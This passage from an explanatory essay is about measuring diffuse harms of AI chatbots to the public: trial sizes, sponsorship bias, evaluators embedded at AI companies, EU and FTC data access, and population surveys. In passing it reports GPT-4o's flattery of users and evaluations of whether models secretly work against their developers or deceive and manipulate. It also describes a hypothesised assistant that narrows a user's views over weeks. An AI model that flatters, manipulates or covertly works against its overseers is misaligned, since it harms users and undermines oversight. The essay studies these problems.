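If only one user in a hundred answered a question about loneliness a month later, 4,000 people would remain in each group, and the smallest detectable difference would be 4 ÷ √4,000, or about 0.06 standard deviations. The study would be nearly as sensitive as the French trial of more than 12,000 people.

An outside team has to recruit and pay its participants. To detect the 0.10 SD fall in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found, a simple trial would need 1,600 people in each group. Paying one group $40 a week to give up AI for two weeks would cost $128,000, before other expenses. If a company ran the trial on its own users, those who answered its question might differ from those who didn't, and people would rightly object to a secret experiment on their mood. But a company could ask for consent and still have far more volunteers than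 a university.

### What companies have published

AI companies have reported some results that do not help them sell chatbots, including Anthropic's trial with programmers, the OpenAI and MIT finding about the heaviest users, and OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of a crisis.

Published studies can't show what a company decided not to study. The OpenAI and MIT trial had no group without a chatbot, but Anthropic's trial included people working without AI, and that comparison produced the unfavorable result. Kehoe's choice of what to measure limited his research in the same way.

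Medicine has better evidence on whether a sponsor's money affects a study's findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled earlier comparisons of drug and medical device studies. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer had favourable results about 27% more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions about 34% more often. Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Company studies were, if anything, better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment.

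So the bias in medicine probably comes more from design choices, such as which rival treatment to compare a drug with, and from leaving disappointing studies unpublished, than from falsified data. Both could happen in AI research. There appears to be no similar review of research on chatbots, and with so few trials it would be hard to learn much from one yet. Regulators also require drug companies to run trials before selling a drug, whereas a chatbot company can choose to run none.

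### Research stopped or withheld

The clearest recent case is from social media. In a 2020 study by Facebook's owner, Meta, and the survey firm Nielsen, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta then ended the project. This became public only in November 2025, through court filings by American school districts suing the company, Reuters reported. Meta's spokesman said the company stopped because the method was flawed.

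That objection has some merit, because people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better. The trial by Zhao and colleagues has the same weakness. But this is a reason to run a better study, and Meta had the means to do so. Five years passed before other scientists could judge the result.

The evidence about AI companies is thinner. In December 2025, Wired reported that, according to people familiar with OpenAI, the company had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left OpenAI, had written to colleagues about a growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI replied that it had expanded its economic research. These claims are a reason for concern, but they don't prove that a suppressed study exists, since nobody outside the company has seen one.

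A company can also influence science by hiding its connection with an author. Hayhurst's unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* was one example, and Rosner adds that Hayhurst had the power to place it because he sat on the journal's editorial committee. In 1977 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published an unsigned commentary that vouched for the safety of cosmetic talc, a mineral that can contain asbestos. The author was a paid consultant to Johnson & Johnson, which sold talcum powder. *The Lancet* retracted the piece in 2026, after Rosner and a colleague sent the editors the evidence. Rosner also has an interest, because he testifies for plaintiffs in lawsuits over asbestos and lead. He discloses this, and the journals accepted his findings.

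### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR; the safety research group Apollo Research; the nonprofit laboratory Transluce; and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

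Apollo and Transluce have different terms. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce published its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks from building AI models | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | How well OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating |
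| What the company can have removed | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| What the evaluator can say about it | That Anthropic removed something, and whether the conclusions depend on it | How the removals affect the conclusions | Whether the restrictions affected the conclusions |

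OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Transluce takes no payment from the company, which supplies only computing, equipment and office space. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will also give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These terms are much better than those the Bureau of Mines accepted from General Motors in the 1920s.

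The first major report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic still removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers move faster.

A committee of British MPs then asked for an explanation. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic's reason may well be genuine, since a rival could profit from details of how it trains models. Readers still have to take METR's word that the evidence supports its conclusions, though this is easier because METR said openly that the evidence was missing.

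Critics also think that OpenAI's assessors have too little access. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

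Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He is most doubtful about Goodfire, whose main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, and compares its role to contract work. He cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

The main limitation of these programmes, for diffuse harm, is their subject matter. OpenAI's first assessments cover models during training and use inside the company, and Anthropic describes its programme in terms of the risks of building models. Transluce's work on manipulation comes closest to studying effects on the public. It will usefully examine whether OpenAI's tests detect a model that manipulates people, but it will not measure whether anyone's judgement, friendships or skills have changed. An evaluator could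 measure that under similar terms if a company agreed, but would need access to usage records and probably permission to contact users.

### What Article 40 reaches

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, gives researchers a right to data whether or not a company wants to share it. It applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU once the European Commission has designated them. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, including by assessing and reducing several risks, among them harm to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being.

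*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two ways researchers can get data under Article 40. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study these risks or to check whether the company's countermeasures work. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on the service. This public data will probably reveal little about chatbots, because people's conversations are private.

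The first route addresses both dependencies. Vetted researchers must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding, and the regulator, not the company, decides whether to approve each request. The company can ask for changes if a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

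It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the law covers. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and OpenAI counts 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that most people experience ChatGPT as a chat, which does not necessarily search the web. The decision does not appear to separate the two functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would then have to assess as well. There is a precedent for a narrower reading, since the Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging.

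Whether the law covers chat or only search makes a large difference to research on loneliness. Suppose a vetted team wanted to know whether people who confide in ChatGPT use it more and more over a year. If the law covers only search, the team could learn how people look up train times and news, but almost nothing about the conversations in which they confide. If it covers chat, the team could request anonymised figures on how long conversations last and how often they turn to personal subjects. The team would still need a survey to find out who became lonely.

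### The Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no equivalent of Article 40, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to hand over documents. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor the harm that companion chatbots might do to children and teenagers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations. It was reportedly seeking records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

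These demands could uncover an unpublished study, as the school districts' lawsuit did with Meta's. But the documents go to the FTC's lawyers, and outside scientists may never see them unless the agency brings a case or publishes a report. The agency is also looking for unfair or deceptive conduct, not measuring whether a product has made millions of people slightly lonelier. A subpoena can produce only existing records, so it can't produce data on users' loneliness if the company never collected any.

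## Proposals to monitor AI's effects on whole populations

To show whether AI is changing a population, somebody would need access to company records and would also have to measure for years how people are doing, including those who don't use AI. NHANES II did this kind of measurement for lead in blood. Researchers' proposals for doing something similar for AI differ mainly in what they would collect: complaints from individuals, long histories of conversations, or measurements of a representative sample.

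### Why complaints alone would miss a small rise

Suppose, using invented figures, that 8.0% of adults have a common condition such as depression, and that a popular chatbot raises the share to 8.4%. In a million adults, cases rise from 80,000 to 84,000. The chatbot caused one case in 21, and nothing distinguishes that case from the other 20. A doctor who blamed the chatbot for a particular patient's depression would usually be wrong, even though the chatbot had made 4,000 people ill.

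Suppose that 1% of people with the condition blame the chatbot and report it to a public database. They would file 800 reports if the chatbot were harmless and 840 if it were harmful. By Columbia University's rule of thumb, the number would have to rise by about 113 to stand out from chance. A news story that raised the share who report from 1% to 1.1% would add 80 reports, twice as many as the harm would.

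Researchers could compare a group of users with a group of non-users, but the groups would have to be very large. With an average rate of 8.2%, the SD is √(0.082 × 0.918), or 0.274. Lehr's formula, with the unrounded 15.7, gives

n ≈ 15.7 × (0.2744 ÷ 0.004)² ≈ 74,000 people in each group

Existing databases of AI incidents are even less suited to finding such a rise. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that these databases mostly collect news events, such as a police force's use of banned facial-recognition software. People noticed ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 because it affected nearly everyone and was easy to joke about online. At about the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises, with spiritual delusions that had often built up over weeks of conversation. Those accounts led to magazine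 stories but did not prompt a rollback.

### Testing reports as they arrive

Reports are more useful if somebody adds them up. In the United States, patients, doctors and manufacturers send suspected vaccine side effects to a national database, and officials look for any that turn up unusually often. Dai and colleagues knew of no public system in mainstream use that did the same for AI.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, worked out a statistical test for such a system. It looks for groups of people who send more than their share of the reports. One version works like a series of bets:

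1. The organisers list the groups that might suffer more than others, such as men aged 18 to 29, and find out what share of all users each group makes up.
2. They decide how much over-representation would worry them. If a group makes up 5% of users and they choose a factor of two, the benchmark is 10% of reports.
3. They give each group an imaginary dollar and bet it on the group exceeding its benchmark. Every report from the group makes the stake grow, and every report from anyone else makes it shrink.
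4. They raise an alarm when a group's stake passes a limit, which is the number of groups divided by the risk of a false alarm they will accept. With 29 groups and a 10% risk, the limit is 29 ÷ 0.1 = $290.

At the largest bet the test allows, a report from the group in step 2 multiplies the stake by 1.9, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends 10% of the reports, the bet is fair, because 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1. Fair bets very rarely turn $1 into $290. If the group sends 40% of the reports, the stake typically grows by about 21% per report and passes $290 after about 30 reports. The real test adjusts the size of the bet as it goes.

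The organisers can check the result after every report without increasing the risk of a false alarm. With an ordinary significance test, anyone who checked every day would eventually see a "significant" result by chance.

Dai and colleagues tried the test on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They ran it on the 2021 reports in the order they had arrived. The test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later research confirmed that young men were at the highest risk. But the researchers already knew which illness to look for, because doctors had published suspicious cases early that year. Doctors can also diagnose myocarditis, and it followed an injection on a known date.

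The test was slower on mortgages, where the researchers simulated complaints from rejected applicants. It needed roughly 400 to 640 reports on average, depending on who complained, to flag a group sending at least 20% more than its share of complaints. To flag one sending at least 80% more, it needed between 4,600 and 16,400.

Some groups may also complain more readily than others. If no group is more than 25% more likely than average to report a harm, a group that sends 1.75 times its share of reports has at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average risk. The reports alone can't show whether the 25% limit is right.

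The test's biggest weakness in detecting diffuse harm is that it compares groups with one another. If a chatbot made all its users slightly lonelier, every group's share of the reports would stay the same and the test would not detect the harm. Rose described this problem in populations where everyone has the same exposure.

One way around this is to compare new reports with earlier ones. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) does this with 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or becoming attached to it began to rise soon after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. A test run continuously on the posts would have detected the growth in emotional use by October 2024, six months before the update that made the model notorious for flattery.

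That is a good result for a cheap method that needs no help from OpenAI. But Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and educated, and people post about what strikes them as new or upsetting. Posts about ordinary uses such as programming declined as ChatGPT became a routine tool, and posts about a harm might decline in the same way once people got used to it, even while the harm grew. The posts also can't show how many people a problem affects. By OpenAI's count, only about 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or emotional matters, but emotional attachment figured in at least 30% of the forum's complaints in the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

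### Judging months of conversation

A report usually describes one bad experience, and a safety test usually scores one answer, but Li and colleagues argue that some harms would show up only over a long series of exchanges. They imagine a user who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. Over several weeks, the assistant learns which explanations the user accepts and keeps offering them, until the user finds it harder to consider any other. They present this as a possibility to investigate, not as an observed effect.

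One proposal is to test assistants over long histories of use, varying how often a worry comes back, the order in which the user reveals things, whether the user objects, how long the gaps between sessions are, and whether the assistant has a memory. Evaluators would check whether the assistant becomes more certain about an unsettled question or brings up a user's weakness in an unrelated conversation. They could also check whether it corrects itself.

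Some evidence already supports this approach, since nearly all the failures in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of flattery came after the first reply. Li and colleagues cite research by Ibrahim and colleagues in which three weeks of repeated conversations with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-life social interactions.

Simulated users make such tests affordable, but they show only how the chatbot behaves. A program playing a distressed person can't become more distressed, so claims about effects on people need evidence from people. That evidence could come from real conversations, which are among the most private records anyone has. Li and colleagues warn against turning this safety work into unlimited surveillance, and ask for consent, limited storage and secure access. They also answer the objection that long studies would delay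 useful products. They say the effort should match the product's role, so a tool for a single task would need much less testing than a permanent personal adviser.

### Ambient and personal exposure

Parikh and colleagues focus on the population rather than the chatbot. They compare most current experiments to studying diet by measuring one meal in a laboratory. They borrow the distinction between personal and ambient exposure from research on air pollution. Personal exposure comes from people's own use of AI, such as asking a chatbot for medical advice. Ambient exposure comes from their surroundings and can reach people who have never opened a chatbot. For example, an insurer may use AI to decide a claim, a hospital may use it to rank emergency patients, and a social media company uses it to choose what appears in a feed.

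This makes non-users a poor control group, just as children with some lead in their blood were. Non-users might be affected because, for example, their friends now confide in chatbots instead of in them. If they experience 30% of whatever effect AI has on users, the study in the earlier example would need 74,000 ÷ 0.7², or about 151,000, people in each group.

For ambient exposure, researchers would do better to compare whole places or periods than individuals. With air pollution they can compare a smoky town with a clean one, but this is harder with AI because a single model update can reach millions of people everywhere at once. Differences between laws may help with such comparisons. The EU requires transparency about high-risk AI, China requires that people can opt out of recommendation systems, and many poorer countries have no AI law.

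### What a standing survey would record

Parikh and colleagues want population health studies to measure AI use routinely, as they already measure diet and exercise. They list five things to record for each person: access to AI, tools used, amount of use, purpose of use, and dependence on the tools. The table combines these with the outcomes researchers most need to follow.

| What to record | How |
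|---|---|
| AI use | The five questions above, checked against usage data from the phones of people who agree |
| Ambient exposure | Whether the person's school, employer, doctor and friends use AI |
| Unaided skill | Short supervised tests without AI, including questions that people also answered before late 2022 |
| Mood | Full scores on standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety |
| Social contact | Loneliness, time spent with other people, and meals eaten alone |
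| Model versions | The product and date of use, with working copies of early models |

Purpose matters because people who use AI equally often may use it for different things. In the American survey that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 30% of black adults used AI for health questions, compared with 17% of all adults, though these groups were small.

The survey should keep full scores because a simple yes or no discards information. If everyone's depression score shifts slightly upwards along a bell curve, a rise from 8.0% to 8.4% in the share above the cutoff corresponds to a shift of about 0.026 SD. By Lehr's formula, detecting that shift in the scores themselves takes

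n ≈ 16 ÷ 0.0264² ≈ 23,000 people in each round

instead of 74,000. NHANES II collected about 10,000 blood samples, so a survey would need to be only two or three times as large. If the chatbot harmed a few people badly and left everyone else alone, however, the average score would barely move. The survey would therefore need to report both.

Stored models would let researchers measure how AI behaved in the past, as hair kept in scrapbooks let them measure past lead exposure in Utah. If someone develops a better test for flattery by 2035, researchers could run it on GPT-4o, provided a company or public archive has kept a working copy with its original instructions and settings. Otherwise they will know only that a study participant "used ChatGPT" in 2025.

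### Releases, outages and bans

A survey can show that loneliness rose as AI use spread, but not that one caused the other. For that, researchers could use events that change some people's exposure and not others', for reasons unconnected with how those people feel. Companies often release a feature in one country before another. Suppose that a chatbot's memory feature arrives in one country six months early, and that surveys in two countries find these invented rates of depression:

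| | Before | Six months later | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the feature | 8.0% | 8.7% | +0.7 |
| Country still waiting | 7.5% | 7.8% | +0.3 |

The feature's estimated effect is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 percentage points, if the two countries would have changed by the same amount without it. The calculation uses four measurements instead of two, which doubles the number of people needed in each, to about 150,000. To detect an effect this small, researchers would probably need medical or insurance records, or the more sensitive full scores.

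Releases that reach everybody at once are much less useful for measuring effects. After OpenAI's April 2025 update, for example, there was soon nobody without it to compare with. For the same reason, the timing of the rise in Reddit posts after GPT-4o's release suggests but doesn't prove that the model caused the rise, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge.

An outage cuts off users whether or not they would volunteer for a trial, so studying one avoids volunteer bias. But outages usually last only hours. That is long enough to show whether people work more slowly or message their friends more, but too short to reveal a lost skill. Bans last longer. In spring 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, roughly as long as the chatbot trials, after an order from the country's data protection regulator. Determined users could get around the block. A regular survey of mood and work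 in Italy and neighbouring countries could have measured the block's effect if one had already been running.

### Whether any government has begun

No government appears to have started a survey that tracks AI use alongside mood, social contact and skill without AI. In April 2026, Parikh and colleagues wrote that no nationally representative survey linked AI use to health. Governments already have some of the data needed, such as school test results and hiring records, and some have begun to take an interest in AI use. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to a November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* briefing from GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

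One survey isn't enough to show whether AI use affects people's health. *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (University of Florida, 2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults. Those who asked AI about their health had 52% higher odds of screening positive for anxiety and 46% higher odds for depression. If 30% of the others screened positive for anxiety, for example, 52% higher odds would mean about 39% among those who asked AI. The study doesn't show that AI caused these differences, and anxious people have a reason to look up their symptoms. Asking the same people again a year later would at least show which came first.

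### Where the comparison with pollution fails

Lead is the same substance in every child, but a chatbot adapts to each user, so two people who both use it for an hour a day have different exposures. It also changes between surveys, and no blood test can measure how much someone has used it. Researchers can partly deal with these problems by recording which version people use, what they use it for and their usage data, but the resulting measure will be less precise than a blood lead level.

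A more fundamental difference is that lead in the blood benefits nobody, whereas a chatbot may help a moderate user and harm a heavy one. If half the users became 0.1 SD less lonely and the other half 0.1 SD lonelier, average loneliness would not change. Parikh and colleagues expect that AI's effects may change from helpful to harmful as use increases, and warn that comparing AI to pollution could lead people to treat ordinary AI use as an illness.

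Analysts would therefore have to look at many groups and outcomes, and the more they look at, the more false alarms they will get. If a survey tested 20 unrelated outcomes a year, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Dividing the 5% among the 20 tests, as Dai and colleagues do with their groups, keeps the overall risk to about 5% but requires nearly twice as many people.

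### The mobile-phone warning

The European Environment Agency's chapter on leaded gasoline includes an alarm that was probably false. In a footnote, Needleman and Gee compare assurances about the safety of mobile phones with early assurances about lead. The agency had warned in 2007, 2009 and 2011 that phones might cause head cancers, especially in young people, and Needleman and Gee objected that others were declaring phones safe for children without any studies of children. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer research agency classified the radiation from phones as possibly carcinogenic.

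The warning had some practical effect. The European Environment Agency's *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk* reports that in 2012 Italy's Supreme Court upheld compensation for a businessman who had used wireless phones for 12 years and developed a tumour, the first such case in the world.

Later evidence mostly pointed the other way. The WHO commissioned *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk*, a 2024 review of 63 articles by Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues. It found that phone users were 1.01 times as likely as others to develop glioma, the main type of brain cancer it examined, with a margin of error of 0.89 to 1.13. The risk did not grow with years of use or hours of calls. For children, adolescents and young adults the figure was 1.06, but the margin was much wider, from 0.74 to 1.51. The review rated the evidence that phones probably do not cause these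 tumours as moderately certain.

Cancer registries, which record new cases across a population, did much to settle whether mobile phones cause brain tumours. Some studies that compared tumour patients with healthy people had found higher risks among phone users, possibly because patients remembered their phone use differently. Karipidis and colleagues report that increases that large would have produced many more brain cancers than countries had recorded. *Trends in the incidence of brain cancer*, a study of Spanish registries, notes that when nearly everyone uses a phone, even a fairly small extra risk should be visible. *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use* reports that most brain tumour rates in the United States stayed stable up to 2021, while phone subscriptions grew to outnumber the population. ARPANSA's *European COSMOS study* (2024) reports that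 researchers used registries to follow 264,574 adults in five European countries and found no evidence that long-term phone use raised the risk.

A few scientists still disagree. Kundi and Hutter (2026), in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies*, propose that phones speed up the growth of existing tumours, which take about 30 years to develop. *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*, a review part-funded by the WHO, cautions that scientists understand too little about the mechanism to know how to apply animal results to people. These are reasons to keep counting tumours, but weak grounds for telling people to give up their phones.

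The original warning about phones was reasonable because there were no studies of children. It did little harm because few people stopped using them. A mistaken alarm about AI could do more harm, for example if it led Sierra Leone's schools to drop the tutoring that had raised maths scores there. Li and colleagues therefore want stronger evidence for strict limits than for mild, reversible measures, such as giving users control over what an assistant remembers. Evidence about phones could accumulate in the meantime because hospitals were already reporting brain tumours to registries. Loneliness has no comparable registry because doctors do not diagnose it.
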